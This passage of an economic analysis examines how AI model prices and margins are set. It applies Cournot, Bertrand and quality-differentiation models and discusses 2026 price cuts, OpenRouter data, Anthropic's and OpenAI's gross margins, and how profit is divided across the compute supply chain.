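| 3 (Cournot) | 4 | 12 | 9 |
| 4 | 2.25 to 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 | 1.25 to 2.50 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

Both developers lose money once each has more than about 5.4 units.

The assumption that firms choose capacity before prices fits AI well, since developers sign contracts for compute years ahead and can change their prices in a day. The assumption that capacity is fixed when they set prices fits less well. Developers use much of their compute for research and training, and could move some of those chips to serving customers if prices were high enough. They can also rent more compute at short notice, although at a high price.

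As Kreps and Scheinkman warned, the result also depends on who gets the cheaper units when they run out. They assumed that the customers who value the product most get them. If the cheaper units went to customers at random, a developer with 3 units could raise its price from 4 to 5 and take in 12.50 instead of 12, so a price of 4 would no longer be stable. They didn't intend the model to describe any real pair of competitors, and they thought it "witless to argue in the abstract" about whether Cournot or Bertrand was right. In *On the relationship between quantity precommitment and Cournot games*, Farahat, Huh and Li find that, under certain conditions, a similar link between the two kinds of competition holds for products that differ.

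With n equal developers, the Cournot price in the example is

price = (10 + n) / (n + 1)

| Developers | Price | Profit of each, before research costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.50 | 20.25 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 9.00 |
| 3 | 3.25 | 5.06 |
| 4 | 2.80 | 3.24 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 0.67 |

With five developers, the price is still two and a half times the cost of capacity. But each developer must also pay for its research, and if that research cost 4, the market would support at most three developers.

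### What a better model can charge

Models aren't equally good, and a customer will pay more for a better one, up to a limit:

highest price = price of the next-best model + what the extra quality is worth to the customer

Suppose a customer values a million tokens at $6 from an open-weight model, $7 from a mid-tier closed model, and $10 from a frontier model. Any company with chips can run the same open-weight model, so competition keeps its price near the cost of running it, say $1. The mid-tier model can then sell for at most $2 and the frontier model for at most $5.

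Now another developer publishes an open-weight model worth $7 that also costs $1 to run. The price limit drops to $1 for the mid-tier model and $4 for the frontier model, although neither model has changed or become cheaper to serve. If the frontier developer then releases a model worth $12, it can charge up to $6. An open-weight model therefore limits the price of its close substitutes, and a developer that wants to keep charging a high price has to keep releasing better models.

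The limit varies between customers. If all of these models translate menus equally well, a restaurant won't pay more than $1 for any of them. A developer that sells only one model has to choose between a high price for a few customers and a low price for many, so it has a good reason to sell several models at different prices.

An 80% price cut made OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models, according to Fortune (2026). Ara Kharazian, an economist at Ramp, told the magazine that businesses would pay high prices, but that "prices are relative to the other products available" and mid-tier models were also very good.

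*Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (Shaked and Sutton, 1982) models firms that decide whether to enter a market, then choose a quality, then set a price. Customers all agree on which product is better, but richer ones will pay more for quality. If two firms choose the same quality, price competition leaves them with no profit, as in Bertrand's model. If the qualities differ, both firms make a profit, and the one with the higher quality makes more.

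If the richest customers have three times the income of the poorest and one product is 10% better than the other, the model's formulas give a price about four and a half times as high for the better product, and five sixths of customers still buy it. The model assumes that production is free and that each customer buys one unit.

If the better product improves further, both firms earn more, because the better firm raises its price and competes less for customers who care mainly about price. On this theory, a developer that is some way behind could gain from a rival's new frontier model, as long as the developer doesn't depend on customers who insist on the best model.

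In the model, only two products survive if the richest customers have between two and four times the income of the poorest. Competition between the best two lowers their prices so far that even the poorest customer wouldn't take a third product for free. If three firms enter anyway, at least two of them choose the highest quality, their price falls to zero, and all three earn nothing.

But AI customers buy different amounts for different tasks, and Fradkin's OpenRouter data suggest that they often disagree about which model is better. Disagreement weakens price competition, because a small discount doesn't win over customers who prefer the other model. The limit to two products therefore doesn't apply literally to AI, but developers still have an incentive to avoid matching a rival's quality exactly.

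### Why scarce compute puts a floor under prices

In the worked example, a developer with spare capacity will sell at any price above zero because idle capacity has no other use. In practice, a developer can usually rent spare chips to someone else or use them for research, and whatever it gives up by serving a customer instead is its opportunity cost.

Suppose the two developers with 10 units each can rent out chips for 3 per unit. Neither will serve a customer for less, so the price stops at 3 instead of falling to 0. Customers use 7 units and the developers rent out the other 13. The developers make a profit of 2 per unit, because they paid only 1 per unit before chips became scarce.

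Companies that host open-weight models face the same price floor. Suppose an open-weight model is worth $7 to a customer and a frontier model is worth $12. If the cost of running the open-weight model rises from $1 to $2, and its price rises with it, the most the customer will pay for the frontier model rises from $6 to $7. Expensive compute therefore raises the prices that customers will accept for closed models, even if those models get no better.

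The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in a 2026 essay that this floor could rise a lot. He calculated that if a model on one H100 chip could do a software engineer's job, the chip should rent for more than $250,000 a year at current salaries, about 15 times its current short-term price. He recognizes that ten million extra software engineers might lower the value of each, but he expects specialization and new inventions to keep it high.

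Patel also thinks expensive compute favors the best model. Suppose one model finishes a job in one chip-hour and a weaker one needs two. A customer would pay up to $2 extra for the better model if a chip-hour costs $2, and up to $20 extra if it costs $20. Even if both models needed the same compute, expensive compute would make the better one look relatively cheaper, because the same large compute bill would be added to either price. Economists call this the Alchian–Allen effect.

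It is less clear whether developers or chip owners would keep the gain if customers paid more for each chip's output. In Patel's account, developers keep it if one or two of them are well ahead of the rest. If several developers have similar models, they bid against one another for chips and the owners get most of it. Earlier evidence fits both outcomes, since Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than its compute while SpaceX charged Anthropic two to three times the ordinary rent.

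This depends on how long the shortage lasts. Patel breaks the threefold yearly growth in computing capacity into three factors: 1.4 from better chips, 1.2 from new factories and 1.8 from factories making AI chips instead of other ones. He expects the shift to AI chips to reach its limit by the end of 2027, because AI will already be taking most of the best production lines. Without that shift, capacity would grow about 1.7-fold a year. Chips will stay scarce only if demand grows faster than that; otherwise rents will fall and bring the floor down with them.

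### Why a developer might sell below cost

A developer that has already committed to paying for compute can lose less by selling below full cost than by not selling. If it has signed for 10 units at 1 each, it loses 10 if it sells nothing, but only 8 if it sells 4 units at 0.50 each. Prices in an overbuilt industry can therefore stay below full cost until contracts end or companies fail.

A developer that sells below opportunity cost could earn more today by renting out its chips, so the low price has to benefit the developer later. It may want data from customers, or expect them to get used to its products. It may also need sales to raise money. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Dwarkesh Patel that a developer without revenue couldn't raise funds or sign contracts for next year's compute, so even a frontier developer that cares mainly about research has to serve customers.

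Whether this works depends on how long customers stay. A subscription that loses $5 a month for a year and then earns $10 a month breaks even after 18 months. That is a long time in a market where the leading developer on OpenRouter changed twice within twelve months.

Companies with other businesses can keep selling AI cheaply for much longer than companies that sell little else, which have to compete with those prices. Benedict Evans, a technology analyst, points out in *How will OpenAI compete?* that some frontier developers will use their models mainly to improve other, more distinctive products.

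### When falling prices raise total spending

Lower prices can increase revenue. If a 1% price cut raises usage by more than 1%, customers spend more. If a tenfold fall in price raises usage thirtyfold, spending triples, but if usage rises only threefold, spending falls by 70%.

In the worked example, lowering the price soon stops raising revenue. Customers spend 24 at a price of 6, 24 at a price of 4, and only 18.75 at 2.50. But real demand has also been growing for reasons other than price. If there were three times as many customers, five developers would still charge 2.50, and total revenue would triple to 56.25 with no change in the margin.

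Demand for tokens has grown far faster than that. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly use on OpenRouter rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026, nearly 68-fold in 15 months. Even if the average price had fallen tenfold a year, spending would have almost quadrupled. Much of this growth came from agents, and some probably came from customers moving to OpenRouter, so a developer might not get the same growth by cutting its own price.

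### Amodei's account of profits

In the same interview, on 13 February 2026, Amodei argued that AI developers make a profit when they underestimate demand and a loss when they overestimate it. Developers sign contracts for compute in advance, so demand determines how much of it serves customers and how much is left for research.

He illustrated this with invented numbers. A developer pays $100 billion a year for compute and uses half of it for customers, who pay $150 billion. It makes $50 billion. Each dollar of compute that serves customers therefore brings in $3, which gives the following results:

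| Share of compute serving customers | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $90 billion | −$10 billion |
| 40% | $120 billion | $20 billion |
| 50% | $150 billion | $50 billion |
| 70% | $210 billion | $110 billion |

Amodei said the developer would stop being profitable if demand fell below half of its compute, but by his own numbers it would break even at one third.

Dwarkesh Patel asked why a developer wouldn't put more of its money into research if progress was so valuable. Amodei replied that research has diminishing returns. Raising its share of compute from 50% to 70% makes the research budget only 1.4 times as large, and the extra $20 billion might do more if spent on serving customers or hiring engineers. He expects developers to settle on a substantial share for research, neither 10% nor 90%, and thinks the gross margin on the rest of the compute will be high enough to pay for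 it.

Amodei also explained why companies were losing money even though each model was profitable. Suppose a model cost $1 billion to train last year, and this year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run. The model has made $2 billion over its life. But if the developer also spends $10 billion this year to train the next model, the company loses $7 billion for the year. On these numbers, the company makes money only if each model costs less than three times as much to train as the last. Amodei expects training costs to level out eventually, because spending on compute can't grow threefold a year forever in an economy that grows by 10% or 20%.

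The last step of his argument uses Cournot's model, in which competition among a few sellers doesn't reduce margins to zero. He expects three or perhaps four companies to sell frontier models, as in cloud computing, because building one takes so much money and expertise. A newcomer would have to spend perhaps $100 billion, and its entry would make the market less profitable. He added that models differ from one another more than cloud services do, which should make margins higher still.

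Amodei didn't explain why developers that post prices would end up at the Cournot price, but Kreps and Scheinkman's result explains it if compute stays limited. His own caution about buying compute helps keep it limited. He said a developer that bought $1 trillion of compute for 2027 and took in only $800 billion would go bankrupt. Fear of bankruptcy keeps each developer's capacity closer to 3 units than to 10.

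Patel's most serious objection was that a developer's margin depends on how much better its model is than the alternatives. He argued that a developer that stopped training would be profitable for about two months and then lose its margin, so it could stay profitable only if progress never stopped. Amodei disagreed and pointed to cloud computing, where three or four companies sell very similar services at a profit.

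Both can be right, depending on who else can sell a similar model. Three developers with equal models and limited chips can still earn a margin, as the table of Cournot prices shows. But if the best models stopped improving, open-weight models would catch up within months, and anyone with chips could sell them. The number of sellers would rise from three to dozens, and the price would approach the full cost of capacity. Amodei's comparison with cloud computing leaves out this competition, because data centres, unlike open-weight models, can't be copied for free.

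The account also leaves out the short-term compute market. In his example, a developer that underestimates demand has to cut back on research and makes more profit. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic instead rented expensive short-term compute and made an operating loss.

Amodei himself raised the objection that if AI models become able to build other AI models, expertise would no longer keep newcomers out. He thought that would make the whole economy more competitive, not only the market for AI models.

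### The argument that models become a commodity

In *Up the Stack*, Arvind Narayanan and Akash Kapur argue that AI models are becoming a commodity, a product, such as coal, that buyers treat as the same whoever sells it. They argue that selling the use of models meets Bertrand's conditions unusually well. At least three companies have frontier models that perform similarly, and hundreds of public tests let customers see this. The companies also have similar costs, and they can serve customers anywhere, unlike railways, which often had local monopolies. Cheaper models make it hard to keep prices high by collusion, and software that sends requests to any developer's model makes switching easy.

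The remaining condition is ample capacity, and in 2026 developers didn't have it. Narayanan and Kapur expect the shortage to be temporary. SemiAnalysis takes the opposite view. Nishball, Patel and Cheang (May 2026) argued that more of the value from AI was going to model developers because customers were getting large returns from tokens.

Kreps and Scheinkman's result implies that ending the compute shortage would not be enough to make AI models a commodity sold at marginal cost. Three developers that forecast demand correctly would build only enough compute to meet demand at the Cournot price, which is above marginal cost. The price would fall to marginal cost only if they built too much compute, or if many more companies could sell an equally good model.

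Overbuilding is plausible. *Up the Stack* recounts that the capacity of telephone and fibre networks grew 186,000-fold in seven years in the late 1990s, after which prices crashed and investors lost about $2 trillion. Airlines typically keep only 2% to 4% of their revenue as profit. But cloud computing and TSMC's chip factories are equally expensive to build and have kept good margins.

In *Ways to think about token pricing*, Evans thinks mobile data is a better comparison for AI than fibre. A fibre network costs a lot to build and little to expand, while mobile networks and AI developers both have to buy more equipment as usage grows. Mobile traffic has grown by several orders of magnitude in 20 years, and the industry takes in about $1 trillion a year, but its share prices have stayed flat because other companies sold the products that people used on their phones. Evans expects AI models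 to follow the same pattern unless something changes, for example if only a couple of companies can afford to build frontier models.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) goes further and claims that open-weight models have already ended the advantage of large-scale pretraining. Its main evidence is that DeepSeek reportedly trained R1 for less than $6 million, but that figure leaves out earlier experiments.

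Another problem with the commodity argument is that if the price only covered the cost of serving customers, no developer could recover its research spending, and all of them would cut it or fail. Narayanan and Kapur avoid this problem because their prediction is about a later period, when bigger training runs no longer bring much improvement. They expect developers to survive by selling products that are harder to replace, such as coding tools and agents that know a company's procedures. Their prediction is therefore compatible with high margins in 2026.

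They also calculate that developers can't recover their investment through volume alone. To recover $4 trillion to $8 trillion over five years at a net margin of 5%, the industry would need $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year. This greatly overstates the problem. Net margin is what remains after all costs, including the yearly charge for data centres wearing out. Revenue that leaves a 5% net margin has already covered most of the investment, so the calculation counts that cost twice.

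### What each theory predicts

Several of these theories predict that an old model will get cheaper after an open-weight model matches it, so seeing that happen can't tell them apart. Periods when developers have idle chips and equally good models would be the most informative, but compute has been scarce throughout 2026. The table lists what each theory predicts and what would count against it.

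| Theory | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Bertrand competition, or models as a commodity | Equally good models sell at about the cost of serving customers, and gross margins shrink towards zero as capacity grows | High gross margins that last after chips stop being scarce |
| Cournot competition with capacity built in advance | Prices stay above full cost with three or four developers, and fall when another enters or when they overbuild | Price wars while every developer's chips are busy |
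| Vertical differentiation | A model's premium depends on its lead over the next-best model, and shrinks when a rival catches up even if costs don't change | Models that keep their premium long after rivals match them |
| Price limit from open-weight models | Closed models fall to near the price of open ones within months of being matched | Many customers paying several times more for a closed model that is no better |
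| Scarce compute as a floor | Token prices, including those of open-weight models, rise or stop falling when chip rents rise | Token prices that fall quickly while rents rise, with no gain in efficiency |
| Amodei's account | Gross margins are high throughout, and companies become profitable when training costs stop growing faster than the gross profit on existing models | Gross margins that fall as training costs level out |

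## What has happened to prices and margins

The theories disagree about which prices should fall, how fast, and for whom, so we need to distinguish three prices. The list price of the best model is what a developer publishes for its top product. The quality-adjusted price is the price of reaching a fixed level of ability with any model. The price of a finished task, which is what customers end up paying, also depends on how many tokens a model uses and how often it fails. Since 2020, the list price of the best model has fallen slowly and unevenly, while the quality-adjusted price has fallen several-fold a year. The price of a finished task can move either way.

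### The list price of the best model

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, collected most of the prices below, and Sacra lists the latest one.

| Model | Date | Price per million input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | $60 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $30 |
| o1 | Autumn 2024 | $15 |
| o1-pro | 2025 | $150 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Autumn 2026 | $10 |

Excluding o1-pro, the price fell sixfold in a little over six years, halving about every two and a half years. But OpenAI could charge ten times as much for o1-pro as for o1 because o1-pro used far more compute on each answer.

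Anthropic's prices are an example of how the best models stay expensive. Its Opus models used to be its best and cost $15 per million input tokens. Opus 5.5 costs $4, but Anthropic now sells a better model, Fable, for $10. The price of Anthropic's best model has therefore fallen by a third, while the price of Opus has fallen by almost three quarters.

Subscription prices have changed even less. Claude Pro costs $20 a month, the same as ChatGPT Plus when OpenAI launched it in February 2023. Developers compete for subscribers mainly through what the $20 includes.

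### Half-lives of cheap and expensive models

Du, of Wuhan University, combined the prices of 318 models on OpenRouter on 28 March 2026, Epoch AI's records of 3,237 models, and 62 prices from developers' price pages and industry reports. The trend over time comes from the 62 prices, which run from GPT-3 to early 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 36 of them.

The study divides models into tiers by input price and fits a curve to each tier:

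price after t years = P₀ × e^(−λt)

P₀ is the starting price and λ is the rate of decline. The half-life, the time a price takes to halve, is ln 2 ÷ λ.

| Tier | Input price per million tokens | Half-life | Fall per year | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Under $0.50 | 1.10 years | 47% | 0.192 |
| Middle | $0.50 to $5 | 1.55 years | 36% | 0.307 |
| Flagship | Over $5 | 3.59 years | 18% | 0.031 |

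Du compares these price trends with Moore's Law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Prices for cheap and mid-tier models have fallen faster than that pace, while flagship prices show no clear decline.

R² is the share of the variation in prices that the curve explains. For flagships it is 3%, so the half-life of 3.59 years is almost meaningless. Even in the economy tier, time explains less than a fifth of the variation.

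Defining the tiers by price is also a problem. If a model counts as a flagship only when it costs more than $5, the flagship tier can never include a $4 model, so it will show little decline whatever happens to the prices of the best models. Du doesn't seem to have applied the limits strictly, because the fitted curve for the middle tier starts at $60.73. The paper's middle-tier example goes from GPT-4 at $30 in March 2023 to GPT-4.1 at $2 in April 2025, which means the price halved about every six months, roughly three times as fast as the fitted rate. I trust the order of the tiers more than the half-lives.

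The same paper looks for a date when the trend changed and finds the strongest break in May 2024 (F = 5.74, p = 0.005). That month OpenAI released GPT-4o, which matched GPT-4 at $5 instead of $30, and DeepSeek released V2 at $0.14. Du concludes that price competition replaced technology as the main cause of falling prices. But the test tried every possible date and kept the strongest, and an ordinary p-value is valid only for a date chosen in advance. The usual 5% threshold for such a search is about 5.86, so the break narrowly misses it, though Du's explanation is still plausible.

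Reasoning models show pricing power more clearly. They cost 83 times as much per token as other models in the third quarter of 2024, when o1 had no rivals. Then DeepSeek released R1 at $0.55 per million input tokens, 96% below o1, and in early 2025 the premium disappeared. By the next quarter it was back, at 23 times, with OpenAI's o3 priced at $10 per million input tokens. Du argues that the premium came from market power, since nobody could profitably sell reasoning at $0.55 if it were inherently expensive to provide. R1 did not quite match o1, so some of the premium was for quality. Either way, vertical differentiation predicts that a premium will collapse when a close substitute arrives and return with the next better model.

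Models that cost more to train also tend to have higher prices. Across 18 models, a tenfold higher training cost went with a price about 2.7 times as high, though the sample is tiny and the link is only borderline significant. If the link holds, a developer that spends ten times as much on training has to recover most of the money by selling more tokens.

Du also tracks concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which sums the squares of the sellers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal sellers score 2,000. The index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34% and DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13%. Du calls the result moderately concentrated, but American competition authorities lowered their threshold for a highly concentrated market from 2,500 to 1,800 in 2023, so a score of 2,086 still counts as highly concentrated.

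Corporate spending is much more concentrated than that. If OpenAI and Anthropic take 86% of it, as Nicolas counts, the index is at least 3,698 even if they split it equally. Market shares that put DeepSeek at 13% probably reflect use more than spending.

### The price of a fixed level of ability

In March 2025 Epoch AI estimated how fast the price of reaching a given score on several tests had fallen. The estimates ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The price of matching GPT-4 on graduate-level science questions fell about 40-fold a year. The fastest falls had all begun after January 2024, so it was unclear how long they would last.

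Du estimates that the price of equal quality fell by 99.3% between early 2023 and late 2025, or about sixfold a year, much slower than Epoch AI's 50-fold. The difference comes largely from the method. Epoch AI looks for the cheapest model that reaches a given score on one test, and a small distilled model can do well on one test but remain poor at much else.

The cause of the fall is harder to establish than its size. Du attributes essentially all of it to better software and model design and none to better chips, but counts as software and design whatever chips don't explain. The paper's productivity index also uses a model's price as its input, so it can't distinguish a developer that accepts a thinner margin from one that has found a better algorithm. The index rose fourfold during 2024 and by only 3.5% over the following year, which could mean that progress stalled or that developers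 stopped cutting their margins.

All the theories predict that a given level of ability will get cheaper over time, so these figures do little to choose between them. The spread of prices at a single moment is more useful. On 28 March 2026 the 318 models cost from $0.01 to $150 per million input tokens, and Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar ability. A gap that large would not last in a commodity market such as coal. Either the models differ in ways that test scores don't measure, or many customers don't shop around.

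### The price of a finished task

Customers want work done, and tokens are only an ingredient. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) gives a formula:

cost per finished task = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) × expected number of attempts

PitchBook notes that a model that succeeds with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average. By that formula, a model at a quarter of the price that needs three tries costs 75% as much as one try with the more expensive model, so PitchBook is wrong to say it is not cheaper. The lower-priced model costs more only if it needs more than four tries or if failures add costs besides tokens.

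They usually do, because somebody has to find out that the attempt failed. Suppose an employee spends $5 worth of time checking each attempt:

| | Frontier model | Cheaper model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per attempt | $4 | $1 |
| Chance of success | 95% | One in three |
| Tokens per finished task | $4.21 | $3.00 |
| Tokens and checking per finished task | $9.47 | $18.00 |

The cheaper model costs less in tokens but far more overall once the cost of checking its work is included. If a computer can check the work for free, as with much programming, the cheaper model costs less overall. On some tasks, a lower price doesn't help because the model never succeeds. Kimi K3 failed every attempt at Surge AI's tax work, so its cost per finished return was infinite.

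Models have been using more tokens per task as they reason for longer and work as agents, so a customer can pay more for each task even though each token costs less.

However, discounts mean that heavy users of agents pay much less than the list price for input, though not for output. An agent rereads the same files many times, and developers charge much less for input that they have already processed and stored. In one recent model of an AI host's finances, 87% to 90% of the input is of this kind. If stored input costs a tenth of the list price and makes up 90% of the total, Opus 5.5's input price falls from $4 to an average of 76 cents.

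Nobody publishes a series of prices per finished task, so the best evidence is how customers respond to their bills. Many complained in the spring of 2026. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes one correspondent who thought some open models were as good "without the price tag". But the same article reports that Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time that April, according to Ramp's payment records. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between the first quarter and the third.

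### The price cuts of 2026

On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%. In September it priced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna at half their predecessors' prices or less. OpenAI attributed the lower prices partly to greater efficiency, including a 20% reduction in serving costs that it credited to its own model.

A 20% saving would fully offset Terra's price cut, but not Luna's. If serving Luna used to cost OpenAI 25 cents for every dollar it charged, the same usage would now cost 20 cents and bring in 20 cents. So either Luna's gross margin was above 75% before the cut, or OpenAI found other large savings, or it now sells Luna below cost.

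Competition from open-weight models probably explains the rest. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 two weeks earlier, and the cut made Luna cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models. This is an example of the price limit, since the price of a closed model fell to the level of open ones soon after the open models caught up.

OpenAI gave up a lot of margin to cut Luna's price by 80%. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the short-run price elasticity of demand on OpenRouter is slightly above 1, so a 1% price cut raises use by a little more than 1%. With an elasticity of 1.1, an 80% cut raises use almost sixfold but revenue by only 17%. Even with the 20% saving on serving costs, OpenAI would spend nearly five times as much on serving Luna to earn that extra 17%. Such a cut makes sense for a developer that has spare chips or wants to attract customers who will later buy something more expensive.

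Anthropic's response was mild, although a rival had just cut one price by 80%. Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens, 20% less than Opus 5. Nolan reports that Anthropic estimated that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is roughly 3.4% of the $17.6 billion or so in revenue it would otherwise have had. The estimate leaves out customers who went to OpenAI because of its prices, whose number can't be determined from Anthropic's accounts. Anthropic still grew by 47% in the quarter.

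PitchBook compared the list prices of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Google and Meta in the third quarter and found them clustered at the low and high ends, with a single frontier model in the middle. Shaked and Sutton's theory predicts something like this, because sellers who choose the same quality compete away their profit.

### Open and closed models on OpenRouter

Open-weight models supplied 70% of paid tokens on OpenRouter in October 2026, up from less than a third a year earlier. Closed models cost about six times as much per token and still received 72% of the spending, so the work that has moved to open models is the cheap, high-volume kind.

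OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. In March 2026 it handled 27 trillion tokens a week. Even at an average of $3 per million tokens, which is probably too high, that comes to about $4 billion a year, less than 3% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined October revenue.

OpenRouter's customers are mostly programmers and small software companies. They can switch models easily and should care more about price than most buyers, which makes the 72% stronger evidence that people will pay for better models. The 70% is harder to generalize, because OpenRouter's figures leave out large companies that buy directly from developers and companies that run open models on their own chips.

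### Anthropic's gross margin

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion and cost of revenue of $4.8 billion, a gross margin of about 86%. Its margin for the first half was 85%, the figure in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. SemiAnalysis's earlier assumption of more than 70% was cautious.

Margin estimates still range from 65% to 85% because people disagree about what counts as the cost of serving customers. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the nine months but reported only $4.8 billion as cost of revenue.

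| What counts as the cost of serving customers | Amount | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's reported cost of revenue | $4.8 billion | 86% |
| 40% of all compute, the share Dylan Patel gives for leading developers | $7.5 billion | 77% |
| Whatever would produce a margin of 65% | $11.6 billion | 65% |

To reach 65%, an analyst has to add $6.8 billion to Anthropic's own figure. That amount could include compute for people who use Claude free, or the commission that Amazon, Google and Microsoft keep when they sell Claude to their cloud customers. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) points out in *Anthropic, First Read* that Anthropic books these sales gross, so its revenue includes the commission.

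The way a developer accounts for cloud commissions can greatly change its gross margin. Suppose a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company, which keeps $25, and serving the customer costs $15. Anthropic's gross margin is 85% if it treats the $25 as a selling expense, 60% if it treats it as a cost of the sale, and 80% if it leaves it out of revenue. Comparing Anthropic's margin with another developer's therefore means little unless both treat commissions the same way.

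Even 65% is far from the commodity price. It's also new, since Anthropic's cost of revenue was about 88 cents per dollar of sales in the first half of 2025. List prices did not rise over that year, so the cost of serving each dollar of sales must have fallen about sixfold, through better software, fuller use of the chips, or customers moving to models with higher margins.

### Why revenue per dollar of compute fell

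Gross margin leaves out research costs. The ratio of revenue to all compute spending includes research compute and is harder to inflate through accounting choices. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) traces this ratio from about 40 cents of revenue per dollar of compute in early 2025. The rest of the table follows from Sacra's figures.

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
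|---|---|---|---|
| First nine months of 2025 | $2.5 billion | $4.4 billion | $0.58 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

Lower token prices explain little of the drop from $2.08 to $1.72, since adding back the $600 million raises the third-quarter figure only to $1.78. Expensive short-term compute can explain all of it. Anthropic would have matched the second-quarter figure if it had spent $1.7 billion less on compute. It spent $5.0 billion under short-term contracts, so paying about 50% more than the long-term rate would be enough to account for the difference. SpaceX charged two to three times the ordinary rate.

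Anthropic doesn't seem to have used the extra chips mainly to serve customers. Cost of revenue was $2.4 billion in the first half and works out to another $2.4 billion in the third quarter, which left the gross margin unchanged. If cost of revenue grew in line with sales during the first half, it rose by about $0.7 billion from the second quarter to the third, while compute spending rose by $4.3 billion. Most of the increase in compute spending probably paid for research and training, so the fixed share of Anthropic's compute bill rose again, to about three quarters.

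Excluding stock-based pay and charitable contributions, Anthropic's operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, though its operating profit in dollars grew slightly. Its operations generated $6.6 billion of cash in the nine months, compared with an outflow of $2 billion a year earlier.

### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion and its cost of revenue was $7.5 billion, according to TechSpot's report on the company's audited accounts. Its gross margin was therefore about 42%, up from a little under 30% in 2024.

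OpenAI's 42% margin is for 2025 and Anthropic's 86% is for 2026, so the gap doesn't show that Anthropic has twice the pricing power. Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's inference costs implies a 2025 margin of about 41%, almost the same as OpenAI's. There are no comparable accounts for OpenAI in 2026, when it cut its prices.

### Which theory fits which customers

The idea that open-weight models limit prices best fits routine work, such as translation or sorting documents. Open models came to process most of the tokens on OpenRouter, and OpenAI cut Luna's price to their level within weeks of a strong new release. Grogan predicted in March 2026 that the cost of running models would approach zero across the whole market, and that companies building on the models would displace the companies making them. Since then, Anthropic's quarterly revenue has grown from $4.7 billion to $17.0 billion at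 a gross margin of about 86%, so the prediction has failed for the most expensive work.

There are two possible explanations for the high margins on difficult work. One is that Anthropic's models are better. More than 80% of the company's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026), as we would expect if customers pay for better models rather than the brand. The other is that capacity is short. SemiAnalysis, as summarized by the economist DeLong, combines the two explanations. It argues that open models are still noticeably worse at serious knowledge work and that chips and power will stay scarce through at least 2027, so anyone with frontier-quality tokens can charge according to the value of the work.

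Third-quarter results help a little to distinguish the two explanations. Mowshowitz blames Anthropic's slower growth on a temporary decline in the quality of its models relative to its rivals'. If quality alone supported its prices, that decline should have shrunk its margin. Growth slowed sharply, but the gross margin held and prices fell by only a few percent. That looks more like a Cournot market, in which every seller's chips are busy and a weaker seller's growth slows before it has to cut prices. But this is only one quarter, and long contracts may have delayed the effect of weaker models on prices and margins.

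Under Cournot, no seller should start a price war during a shortage, but OpenAI's cuts can still fit the model because the shortage was uneven. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.5 times Anthropic's compute, and by July it had roughly half of Anthropic's revenue. Free users take up some of OpenAI's chips, but it probably had more room to serve new customers than Anthropic, which was already renting compute from a competitor. In Kreps and Scheinkman's model, too, the seller with spare capacity undercuts the other.

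Amodei's account fits gross margins reasonably well in 2026 and less well in 2025, when the cost of serving customers took up most of Anthropic's revenue for half the year. His prediction that developers will become profitable when training costs grow more slowly remains untested, because that growth hasn't slowed.

### Who keeps the profit

Tunguz (2026), in *Who Captures the Most Margin in AI?*, uses company filings and some modelling to trace spending from the power plant to the finished software. He converts every price to dollars per watt of computing capacity per year, which is equivalent to millions of dollars per megawatt per year. His example is a company that hosts an open-weight model and sells its tokens to a software maker. He calculates the software maker's price, $25 per watt per year, by assuming it has a 40% gross margin.

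| Layer | Price charged per watt per year | Kept after paying the layer before | Share of gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | $0.80 | $0.80 | 3% |
| Data centre | $1.98 | $1.20 | 5% |
| Cloud company that owns the chips | $9 | $7 | 28% |
| Company that runs the model | $15 | $6 | 24% |
| Software maker | $25 | $10 | 40% |

The software maker's 40% is an assumption, so its place at the top depends on that assumption. The cloud company's share is much smaller than it looks, because the $7 is before depreciation on its chips and interest on its debt. That row is based on CoreWeave, which had revenue of $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026, depreciation of $1.89 billion and interest of $846 million. Scaled to the table, depreciation is about $4.70 of the $7 and interest about $2.10, which leaves almost nothing. CoreWeave lost $709 million that quarter.

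Most of that depreciation pays for chips, but the table leaves out the companies that make them. Nvidia's gross margin was about 75% in its financial year to January 2025. If $4 of the $4.70 is spent on Nvidia chips at that margin, Nvidia keeps $3 as gross profit, far more than the cloud company that buys the chips keeps.

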